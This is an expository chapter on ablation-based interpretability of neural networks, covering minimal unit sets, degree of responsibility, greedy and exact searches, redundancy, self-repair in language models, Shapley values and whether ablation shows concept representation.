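Putting units back one at a time reveals any idle members in the four-unit network, but this check can fail when units cancel each other out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example using a set of components to keep rather than remove. One component outputs the correct answer, $x_2$, and two others both output $x_1$. The network combines the outputs with "exclusive or", which cancels two identical values. The network is right with all three components and wrong if any one is dropped, so the set appears to have no idle members. But dropping both copies of $x_1$ leaves the correct answer.

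Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four grades of minimality:

| Grade | Requirement for a set that works |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Dropping at least one particular component breaks it |
| Locally minimal | Dropping any single component breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | Dropping any group of components breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | No set with fewer components works |

Yavuz searched for the smallest groups of neurons that could change a language model's answer (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, 2026). Yavuz originally checked each group by putting back one neuron at a time, and later corrected the check to cover every smaller subset.

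The one-at-a-time check is safe if the target is monotone. For removal, this means that once removing a set of units makes the network fail, removing more units never makes it succeed again. The four-unit network has this property, but a target based on accuracy may not, because some units have negative gains and removing one more unit can raise accuracy back above $\tau$.

### Degree of responsibility

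Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a measure that gives units like $b$ partial credit, starting with the example of elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, because switching it would change the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote is decisive, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote contributed. Any voter would become decisive if five others had voted the other way.

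The degree of responsibility of a cause is

$$r=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. Each supporter has a degree of 1 in the 6–5 vote and 1/6 in the 11–0 vote. If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on something, its degree is 0.

For a network, $k$ is the smallest number of other units that an experimenter must remove first so that the network still succeeds but fails once the unit in question is also removed. Removing unit $a$ alone makes the network fail, so $k=0$ and its degree is 1. Removing unit $b$ makes the network fail only after $c$ and $d$ have been removed, so $k=2$ and its degree is 1/3. Units $c$ and $d$ also have $k=2$ and a degree of 1/3.

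*Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026) uses a later version of the formula, in which a cause can consist of several variables. The degree is 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and other variables that the test has to control. In this version, $b$, $c$ and $d$ can form one cause of three units that requires no other changes, so $b$ again has a degree of 1/3.

These degrees are for a single photograph and can differ between photographs. Suppose all four units are on in 60 of 100 photographs, while only $a$ and $b$ are on in the other 40. Unit $b$ has a degree of 1/3 in the 60 photographs and 1 in the other 40, so its average is 0.6. Unit $c$ has a degree of 1/3 in the 60 and 0 in the 40, so its average is 0.2. Chockler and Halpern define blame as a similar average, taken over the situations that a person considers possible.

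The measure still discards information, because it depends only on the smallest set that a unit belongs to. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players in which both $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ can bring about the outcome. All three players have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both sets and the others belong to only one each. Shapley values, which average a unit's gain over all orders in which the units could be added, take every set into account.

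### When several smallest sets tie

In the four-unit network, $\{a\}$ is the only smallest set to remove, but $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{a,d\}$ tie as the smallest sets to keep. If the network also needed a fifth unit, $e$, removing $e$ alone would make it fail, so $\{a\}$ and $\{e\}$ would tie as the smallest sets to remove.

Reporting every tied set is the most complete solution, but the list can be long. In one of Yavuz's experiments, with only 12 neurons per question, between 15 and 306 minimal sets produced at least half of the full group's effect.

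A shorter solution is to report the units that all the tied sets share. The three smallest sets to keep all contain $a$, which correctly identifies $a$ as the unit the network cannot do without. But $\{a\}$ and $\{e\}$ share no unit, even though both units are essential. Sets can also overlap in pairs without all sharing a unit, as $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ do.

An experimenter who needs a single set can use held-out photographs to choose the one whose removal lowers accuracy most on the class, or the one whose removal lowers accuracy least on other classes. Either way, the final measurement needs new photographs to avoid selection bias.

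Yavuz's main experiment suggests that alternative sets of units are common. It asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, which they correctly answered with "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their outputs with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character was. The models then usually ranked the answer to the simpler question, in this case "Simba", above the original answer.

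Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. The smallest subset that switched the preference to "Simba" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all the questions, the smallest subsets ranged from one neuron to eight.

For some questions, either of two minimal subsets with no neurons in common could switch the preference on its own. This happened for 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. The two subsets are not always tied, since their sizes can differ.

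Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a small margin between the two answers, but in only 4 of 13 with a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so the exact difference is weak evidence. We would expect a difference in this direction, though, because more sets of units can overcome a small margin. For the same reason, an experimenter should expect more alternatives with an accuracy target of 64% than with one of 53.5%.

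The replacement value also affects which sets qualify. In a separate experiment with questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. A search that zeroes units to find the smallest qualifying set could therefore return units that supply a nearly constant number and carry little information about the class.

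### Ranking and greedy removal

An experimenter cannot test every subset of a layer's units, so most studies use a shortcut. The 512 units of conv5_3 form 130,816 pairs, about 22 million sets of three and 2.8 billion sets of four. If each run over the test photographs took one second, testing all the pairs would take 36 hours, all the sets of three 257 days and all the sets of four 90 years.

The method that takes the least computation is to rank units by their individual gains and start from the top, as Bau and colleagues did with units and Chen and colleagues did with single weights. If the effects of removal added up, ranking would always find the smallest set, because the units with the largest gains would have the largest total. Yavuz's 12-neuron groups came fairly close to this, since a sum of individual effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between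 subsets. However, Yavuz had chosen most of those neurons for their individual effects, which could have excluded neurons that matter only in combination.

Other networks are less additive. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together reduced performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. A ranking by individual gains would place such a pair too low.

Greedy removal takes out one unit at a time. After each step, it remeasures each remaining unit's conditional gain, which is how much removing that unit would add to the effect of the earlier removals. Zhou and colleagues tested this method separately for each class on the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet they had trained on places. Finding ten of the layer's 256 units this way takes about 2,500 runs per class, while testing every set of ten would take about 280 quadrillion.

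Removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The intact network's average was 50.6%, so these drops amount to over half and roughly four-fifths of its accuracy on that class. Removing units at random instead made almost no difference. The true drops are probably somewhat smaller, because Zhou and colleagues used the same photographs to choose the units and to measure the drops.

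The comparison with random units shows that greedy removal finds sets that matter, but not that it finds the smallest ones. Take the earlier example of units $u$ and $v$, whose removal did far more harm together than separately, add a third unit, $w$, and set a target of 70%:

| Units removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| $u$ | 78% |
| $v$ | 77% |
| $w$ | 74% |
| $u$ and $v$ | 68% |
| $u$ and $w$ | 72% |
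| $v$ and $w$ | 71% |
| $u$, $v$ and $w$ | 62% |

The smallest set is $\{u,v\}$. Both shortcuts start with $w$, which has the largest individual gain, and add $v$. Accuracy is then 71%, so they have to remove $u$ as well and end up with all three units.

One remedy is to try restoring each unit at the end. Restoring $w$ leaves accuracy at 68%, which still meets the target, so the set didn't need $w$. Another is beam search, which keeps several promising sets at each step instead of one. A search that kept the best two single units, $w$ and $v$, would try adding $u$ to $v$ and find the smallest set directly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language models, lists beam search among the common workarounds, along with grouping similar neurons before removing them.

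Putting units back does not always lead to the smallest set of removed units. Suppose an experimenter removes all four units of the invented network, then restores as many as possible while the network still fails. If the experimenter restores $a$ first, the network still fails because it has no lift detector, so $a$ stays restored. Restoring $b$, $c$ or $d$ as well would make the network succeed, so the removed set is $\{b,c,d\}$. If the experimenter restores $b$, $c$ and $d$ first, the removed set is $\{a\}$. Both sets are minimal, and only the order of the tests determines whether the search finds the smallest one.

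An experimenter could also search for influential groups first. In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) applied the degree of responsibility to the pixels of a photograph, hiding pixels instead of removing units. Here $k$ was the smallest number of other pixels they had to hide before one pixel became decisive. Calculating this exactly would have taken too long, so they divided each photograph into four regions, calculated a degree for each, and subdivided only those with a degree above zero. This works well for photographs because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object. Units in a layer have no such arrangement, so an experimenter would first have to group them by how similarly they respond.

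### Why the smallest set is hard to find

The survey describes the search for the right group of neurons as NP-hard. In the worst case, every known exact method for such problems takes exponentially longer as the problem grows, but a particular network may still be easy to analyse.

Sharma and Srivastava prove a stronger result for models of biological circuits, where even finding the single neurons whose silencing eliminates a behaviour is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE covers all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as those in NP. Finding even approximately the smallest set of neurons to keep is also PSPACE-hard.

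That result does not carry over to image classifiers like VGG-16. Its proof relies on circuits with loops, in which a neuron's state can depend on its own earlier state, so it may take a very long time to determine whether the output neuron ever switches on. A convolutional classifier has no loops and finishes after a fixed number of steps. Testing one set of units is therefore easy, and 512 tests are enough to find every unit whose removal alone reaches the target. The general problem is hard because there are so many possible sets.

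### Exact and certified methods from 2026

Hadad and colleagues reduce the number of tests by using the relationship between sets to keep and sets to remove. They call a set a blocking set if removing it makes the network fail. If the target is monotone, any set to keep must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest set that does so is called a minimum hitting set. Finding it is also NP-complete, but existing software can often find it quickly.

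The method tests removals in order of size. In the four-unit network it works as follows:

1. Removing each unit alone shows that $\{a\}$ is a blocking set. This is already the smallest set to remove.
2. The smallest set that contains a member of $\{a\}$ is $\{a\}$ itself, but keeping only $a$ is not enough, so the search continues.
3. None of the pairs without $a$ is a blocking set. Pairs that include $a$ need no test, because they already contain one.
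4. Removing $\{b,c,d\}$ makes the network fail, so this is a second blocking set.
5. The smallest sets with a member of both are $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{a,d\}$. Keeping any of them works, so no smaller set to keep exists.

If the search stops early, the hitting set still gives a lower limit on the size of the set to keep. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components in small image networks. In some runs, an ordinary greedy search found a set of exactly this minimum size, which proves that no smaller one existed.

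They also replaced tests on sample images with a mathematical proof that the reduced network's scores stay close to the original's for every image within a small range around the chosen ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, greedy search with ordinary tests took 0.23 seconds and kept 16.5 filters on average, but only 46.5% of the sets it found stayed accurate over the whole range. Requiring the proof raised the time to about 50 minutes and the number of filters kept to 19.2. On the other three image collections, between 9.5% and 27.6% of the sets found with ordinary tests stayed accurate over the whole range.

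The proof that the target is monotone also assumes that the removed components can take any values they could have on a range of images, including mixtures of values from different images. Such mixtures may never occur in the intact network, as the example of the snow and white-ground units showed. The guarantees also concern the network's scores near particular images, not its accuracy on a class.

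*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an exact search for all the minimal causes of a prediction. The search is applied to a network's inputs, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, not its units. The paper's definition of a cause allows an experimenter to hold other variables at their actual values but not to change them. Applied to the four-unit network, this definition would give $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c,d\}$, the two minimal sets to remove.

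The search saves time by ruling out many possibilities at once. For each candidate cause, it leaves open which of the other variables to hold fixed and calculates the range of outputs that the network could give. If no output in this range would change the prediction, the search discards the candidate. If every output would change the prediction, the search confirms the candidate as a cause. Otherwise it picks one of the open variables and calculates the range twice, once with that variable held fixed and once without.

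With a limit of three minutes per run, this search completed every test with up to 28 variables, while checking the cases individually worked only up to 20. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all did at 34. Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so reporting only one would have been incomplete. Another 13.0% had exactly one, and 18.3% had none. The test problems were artificial, so these percentages may not apply to units in an image classifier.

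This search would take far too long on a layer of 512 units. It is more practical to choose a short list of units and test every subset of it, as Yavuz did. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes similar tests on groups of seven to nine neurons and reports the best and worst subset to keep at each size. The 20 most important ski resort units have about a million subsets, which would take 12 days to test at one second each. The results would show whether any of the 20 were idle. But the smallest set found within the list may not be the smallest in the layer. A list based on individual gains would include $a$ and leave out $b$, $c$ and $d$, since removing any one of those three changes nothing.

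## Why can a unit matter yet show no effect when removed alone?

The four-unit network needs unit $a$ and at least one of $b$, $c$ and $d$. Removing only $b$, $c$ or $d$ doesn't change accuracy, because either of the other two is enough, so each has an accuracy gain of zero. Yet the network fails if all three are removed. Single-unit gains can also overstate contributions by counting the same accuracy for two units. Both errors occur because a unit's effect depends on which other units are still working.

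### Redundancy and cooperation

Two units are redundant if either is enough on its own, and they cooperate if the network needs both. The table gives made-up accuracies for one class. The intact network scores 80% on that class, and chance is 50%.

| | Without $u$ | Without $v$ | Without both | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 | 30 | +30 |
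| Both units are needed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Separate contributions | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The single gains of the redundant units add up to zero, although 30 points depend on the pair. Those of the cooperating units add up to 60 points, twice as much as the network can lose. The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses:

$$I(u,v)=\big[A(c)-A_{-\{u,v\}}(c)\big]-\mathrm{gain}(u,c)-\mathrm{gain}(v,c)$$

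The interaction also equals the change in one unit's gain when the other unit is already missing. In the earlier example, accuracy fell by 2 points without $u$, 3 without $v$ and 12 without both, so the interaction is 12 − 2 − 3 = 7 points. Removing $u$ first raises the gain of $v$ by the same 7 points, from 3 to 10.

Testing every pair of units can still miss redundancy. In the four-unit network, removing $b$ and $c$ together does no harm, so their interaction is zero, and so is that of every other pair among the three. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a standard extension to larger groups. If $L$ is the loss from removing a set of units, the three-way interaction is

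$$I(b,c,d)=L(bcd)-L(bc)-L(bd)-L(cd)+L(b)+L(c)+L(d)$$

Only the first term is not zero, so the interaction equals the network's entire loss.

How units interact depends on how the network uses them, as well as on what information they carry. Suppose two units always produce identical outputs, and a later unit switches on if their sum exceeds 5. If each outputs 8 on ski resorts, either one is enough to switch it on, so the two are redundant. If each outputs 4, the later unit needs both, so they cooperate. The two units carry the same information in both cases.

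Two units can also determine a class together even though neither is informative alone. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives the example of two on-off units and a class that is present when exactly one of them is on. If each unit is on for a random half of the images, neither has any class selectivity. Yet fixing one at zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the network is then right only when that unit would have been off. Single ablation therefore shows that both units are essential, which any measure of their individual responses would miss.

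### Removing growing groups of units

Amjad and colleagues argue that most networks have far more units than they need, so removing one unit often has too little effect to reveal anything about it. They removed growing groups instead, in an order set by how much each unit's output reveals about the class. One of their measures was mutual information:

$$I(T;Y)=H(T)-H(T\mid Y)$$

Here $T$ records whether a unit is on or off, $Y$ is the class, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A unit scores zero if knowing the class does not help predict whether the unit is on. The experiments used small networks that classified digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, and the results were averaged over 35 or 50 trained copies of each.

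When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of the digit network together, removing the least informative ones hurt performance more than removing units at random. This resembles the finding of Morcos and colleagues that informative units matter no more than others. But the least informative units were mostly in the first layer, which supplies general features to the second. Ranking each layer separately revealed a pattern that the combined ranking had hidden, in which removing the most informative units generally hurt performance the most, at least in networks with ReLUs.

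Removing units in groups also revealed redundancy. In the clothing network, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of 100 second-layer units had a negligible effect, even though units in that layer carried a lot of information about the class. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, ranking units by information did little better than ordering them at random. Amjad and colleagues think these units are informative mainly in combination. The results may not carry over to convolutional classifiers, because all the networks were fully connected (every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer) and the relationship between a unit's information and the effect of removing it was weaker with batch normalisation.

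Bau and colleagues ranked the units of their scene classifier by how much accuracy dropped when each was removed alone, so a unit whose role another unit could fill could have ranked too low. However, removing the top 20 units together left accuracy on ski resorts close to chance, so the remaining units could not make up for much of the loss.

### When later parts of the network compensate

In the four-unit network, $c$ and $d$ behave the same whether or not $b$ is present. In other networks, later parts change their output when an earlier part is removed and partly compensate for its absence. This requires no retraining, because the later parts respond to different input with the same weights.

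Much of the evidence comes from language models, where researchers call the effect self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named player plays. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the score of the model's predicted next word. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on another prompt and measured how far the score fell.

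McGrath and colleagues expected that removing a layer would lower the predicted word's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the removal might also disrupt later layers. For most layers, the score fell by less. After they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the predicted word. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect. The model had trained without dropout, which rules out an earlier suggestion that this self-repair exists only because dropout prepares a network for missing parts.

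Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the head's direct contribution to the correct word's score minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Repair was usually partial, and it varied so much from word to word that removing a head sometimes raised the correct word's score.

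They attributed possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation, a step that divides the model's summed output by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head often makes that sum smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. In an invented example, the correct word has a score of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and normalisation scales up what remains by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5, or 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded to the removal.

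Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed one in the study that treated every ablation as a dose. They argue that the compensating parts already oppose a unit's signal before the unit is removed. Suppose one unit adds 10 to a score and a later unit subtracts 6 in response, for a net effect of 4. Removing the first unit also stops the later one from subtracting, so the score falls by only 4, and it looks as if a backup has switched on.

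A single deletion cannot separate these explanations, because it only compares the model with and without the signal. Ahmad and colleagues instead weakened the signal gradually. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. They tested 81 later directions in the four models, mostly single neurons, whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity. As the signal weakened, the contributions of 68 directions changed in a nearly straight line. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

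In one model, a counterweight's contribution to the correct verdict went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the signal weakened and then reversed. A unit that is harmful in the intact network can thus be useful in a damaged one, and this is a reason to be cautious about units with negative gains. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. However, the straight-line result is based on only a few doses and on neurons chosen for their connection to one task.

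Other work fits parts of this account. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct one another several times on nearly every word in ordinary use, with nothing removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads from a small language model, one after another. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copied words suppressed less. By the tenth removal, suppression had almost no further to fall, so this form of compensation has a limit. The backup heads responded only when the removed heads were missing from the whole model, not when the experimenters cut just the direct connections to them, so their response evidently depended on other changes in between.

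An experimenter can look for backups by measuring gains again after a removal. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads that supply the name in GPT-2's name task, the model's margin for the right name changed by 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing those heads together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals did in total.

Gong and colleagues tested whether they could have found the eight backups without already knowing which heads they were. They ranked the other heads by how much each one's effect grew after the three main heads were removed. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by single ablation in the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the method detects backups for specific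 components. The experimenter has to choose what to remove first, which can be difficult. In the four-unit network, removing $b$ still has no effect after $c$ is gone, and its effect appears only when both $c$ and $d$ are gone.

Researchers have studied compensation much less in image classifiers than in language models. Only three layers follow conv5_3 in Bau and colleagues' network, so fewer layers could compensate for a unit removed there than in a language model with dozens of layers.

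### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Start with every unit removed, add the units back in a random order, and record how much performance changes when unit $u$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

$$\phi_u=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{u\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{u\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

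Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ units, $S$ is the set of units that arrived before $u$, and $V$ of a set is performance with only the units in that set working.

For the four-unit network, let $V$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The four units can be added in 24 orders. Adding $a$ makes the network work in every order except the six where it comes first, because at least one other unit must already be present. Its value is 18/24, or 3/4. Adding $b$ makes the network work only if $a$ is already present and $c$ and $d$ are not, so the order must begin with $a$ and then $b$. Two orders do, so $b$ has a value of 2/24, or 1/12, as do $c$ and $d$.

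The four values add up to 1, the network's whole performance. By comparison, the single gains were 1 for $a$ and 0 for the rest, and the degrees of responsibility were 1 and 1/3. The Shapley value is the only measure that adds up this way and meets three other conditions: units that never change performance get zero, interchangeable units get equal values, and values for two performance measures can be added together. Because of this last condition, a unit's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the separate classes if each class has the same number of images.

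A Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over every order in which the units can be added, so it does not show whether units are redundant or cooperate. If two units are redundant, the first one added gets all the credit, and if they only work together, the second one does. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so it averages half the credit in both cases. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) also notes that individual contributions cannot reveal overlap or dependence between units, and recommends analysing pairs as well.

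### Lesions in several places at once

Biologists who disabled genes or neurons one at a time also often saw little change. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) pointed to duplicate genes and alternative pathways as possible reasons. They used Shapley values to combine the results of multiple lesions.

In one example, Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments on the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose sensory neurons guide it towards food. The experimenters had used a laser to destroy different combinations of eight pairs of neurons. They had tested only 31 of the 256 possible combinations of intact and destroyed pairs, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rest. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in held-out experiments, depending on the substance that attracted the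 worms.

A pair called ASE mattered most for all four attractants. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that worms found the attractant better on average without it. Later experiments showed that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals. For three of the attractants, each pair also contributed less when the other was intact, which a list of single effects would not have shown.

Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, tested methods that use brain damage to infer which areas a task depends on. Using the actual brain damage of 581 stroke patients, they simulated how well each patient would perform if the task depended on one or two chosen areas, so they knew the right answer. In some simulations the two areas were redundant, and performance failed only if both were damaged. Shapley analysis and a machine-learning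 method identified the chosen areas more accurately than methods that examined one area at a time.

However, the one-area methods also blamed the wrong areas when only a single area mattered. A stroke often damages neighbouring areas together, which can make a harmless injury look like the cause of a deficit. Only part of this advantage carries over to artificial networks, because an experimenter can choose exactly which units to remove. The experimenter also doesn't need to predict missing results. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) explain in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, whereas in an artificial network one can record how every unit responds to any ablation.

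### Neuron Shapley

The main obstacle in an artificial network is the number of combinations. Inception-v3, the image classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its final layer and therefore $2^{17{,}216}$ possible sets. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values from a sample:

1. Put all the filters in a random order.
2. Remove them one at a time in that order, fixing each at its average output, and credit each filter with the resulting drop in accuracy on a random batch of 128 images.
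3. Stop once accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, and credit the remaining filters with zero.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each filter's credits.
5. Stop measuring filters that are clearly inside or clearly outside the top 100.

The last step comes from research on "multi-armed bandits", the problem of how a gambler should divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In a smaller network, this step reduced the number of measurements to about 9% of what plain sampling required, and its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling. Stopping early gave a further reduction of roughly a factor of ten.

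Removing the ten highest-valued filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to random guessing. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou measured these drops on separate test images, so selection bias cannot explain them.

They also calculated Shapley values for individual classes and compared the resulting rankings with rankings by the size of a filter's weights, the size of its response, and the drop in accuracy when it alone is removed. For the four classes they show (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing filters in Shapley order lowered accuracy on the class most effectively. This is evidence that the drop from removing one filter alone is a weaker guide to which filters to remove together. Because the test removes groups, it does not show that this drop misstates what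 the intact network would lose without that one filter.

The closest competitor was conductance, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. To calculate it, an experimenter gradually changes a black image into the real one and adds up how much of the change in the class score passes through a unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(y)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

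Here $F$ is the class score, $y$ is the unit's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for the black image to 1 for the real one. Conductance can reveal redundancy without removing any units. Suppose the score is $u+v$, capped at 1, and the two units' outputs, $u$ and $v$, both rise steadily from 0 to 1. The score reaches 1 halfway, so each unit gets a conductance of 1/2, although removing either one alone would leave the final score at 1.

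In tests on 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between a filter's conductance and the drop in class score from removing that filter alone. Ghorbani and Zou report that reducing Inception-v3 to random guessing took twice as many removals when filters were ranked by conductance as when they were ranked by Shapley value. For the carousel class, removing the top ten filters by conductance left accuracy at 64%, while removing the top ten by Shapley value left it at 20%. This test used only 25 photographs, so these figures correspond to 16 and 5 correct answers, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

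Filters can also have negative Shapley values. In a network that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a test set balanced by sex and skin colour. Accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. They also trained a version of this network with dropout, which better withstood the loss of its highest-valued filters, although removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

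### Cost and an objection

Calculating the values for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. The calculation used about 3,000 random orders, most of which stopped within 1,500 removals, so it needed up to about 4.5 million tests on small batches. Removing each filter alone takes 17,217 tests. Dixit and colleagues needed almost nine days on one graphics processor to sample 1,000 orders for a language model with 256 large components.

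A more basic objection is that the Shapley value averages over heavily damaged networks, which may be poor evidence of how the intact one behaves. A given filter is removed first in only one of every 17,216 random orders, so the effect of removing it alone has almost no weight in the average. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of the filters at random breaks Inception-v3. In roughly 90% of orders, a filter is therefore removed after the network has already failed, and it gets little or no credit. Most of its value comes from networks that are missing hundreds of filters but still partly work.

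In the four-unit network, the intact network always fails without $a$, but the Shapley value of $a$ is only 3/4 because in a quarter of the orders it is added first and has no effect without other units. The 1/12 for $b$ comes entirely from networks without $c$ and $d$. The single gain is the right measure of how much the intact network would lose without one unit. The Shapley value is more useful for finding units that matter when others fail.

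An experimenter could compromise by limiting the average to networks with only a few missing units. Those networks would behave more like the intact one, but the values would no longer add up to the total performance. The limit would also determine which backups the experimenter could detect. In the four-unit network, $b$ would still get a value of zero unless the limit allowed at least two other units to be missing.

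## Does a fall in accuracy show that the unit represents the concept?

Accuracy gains and Shapley values measure how much a unit matters, and neither depends on what the unit responds to. To say what an important unit means, an experimenter combines the measurement with the unit's label. The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. The unit's strongest activity overlaps with snow.
2. Removing the unit lowers accuracy on ski resorts.
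3. Therefore the network recognises ski resorts partly by their snow.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. A unit might respond to both snow and conifers, and removing it might make the network misclassify ski resorts only because the network no longer detects the conifers. Or the unit might respond to any smooth white surface, in which case "snow" is too narrow a description.

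### What else the unit responds to

A unit that network dissection labels with a concept can still respond mostly to other things. Suppose snow covers 2% of the area of the images, and a unit has an IoU of 10% for snow. By construction, the unit is active on 1% of the area. An IoU of 10% then requires an overlap of about 0.27% of the area, because 0.27/(1 + 2 − 0.27) is about 0.10. So only 27% of the unit's strongest activity falls on snow, though snow can still be the best match among the listed concepts.

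The list of concepts can also mislead. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron whose best match on a fixed list was "pool table", although it responded more strongly to weightlifting. The method starts with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A language model then proposes new concepts, an image generator makes five pictures of each, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model had proposed the highest-scoring concept for 25% of neurons on average. If removing the neuron in the example lowered accuracy on gyms, an experimenter who relied on the fixed list might conclude that the network uses pool tables to recognise gyms.

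In a convolutional network, an experimenter can test the snow explanation by setting only part of the unit's map to zero, first where the mask marks snow and then, in a separate run, everywhere else. If ski resort accuracy falls only in the first run, the drop is probably due to losing the unit's response to snow. The separation is imperfect because each position in a late layer depends on a large patch of the photograph, which can include both snow and trees.

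### Two conditions for representing a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes that part of a network represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions. The part must be active when the network receives examples of the concept (co-activation), and removing or manipulating the part must take away or change the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it.

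Network dissection tests whether a unit activates together with a concept, and ablation tests the unit's functional role. A unit can pass either test and fail the other. It might be active on snow but have no influence on later layers, or it might help the network classify ski resorts for reasons unrelated to snow.

Freiesleben argues that the evidence for single units is weak on both conditions. Even the best examples in the 2017 network dissection study had an IoU of only about 30%. In the ResNet ranked as most interpretable in that study, only a small fraction of units had an IoU above 4% for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Yet as many as 37 units matched the airplane concept.

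To assess the units' functional role, Freiesleben cites the class-by-class removals by Zhou and colleagues, and says that they reduced class performance by around 8% on average and by 50% in an extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably only slightly reduce the ResNet's ability to detect airplanes, and counts this as evidence that the units don't represent airplanes.

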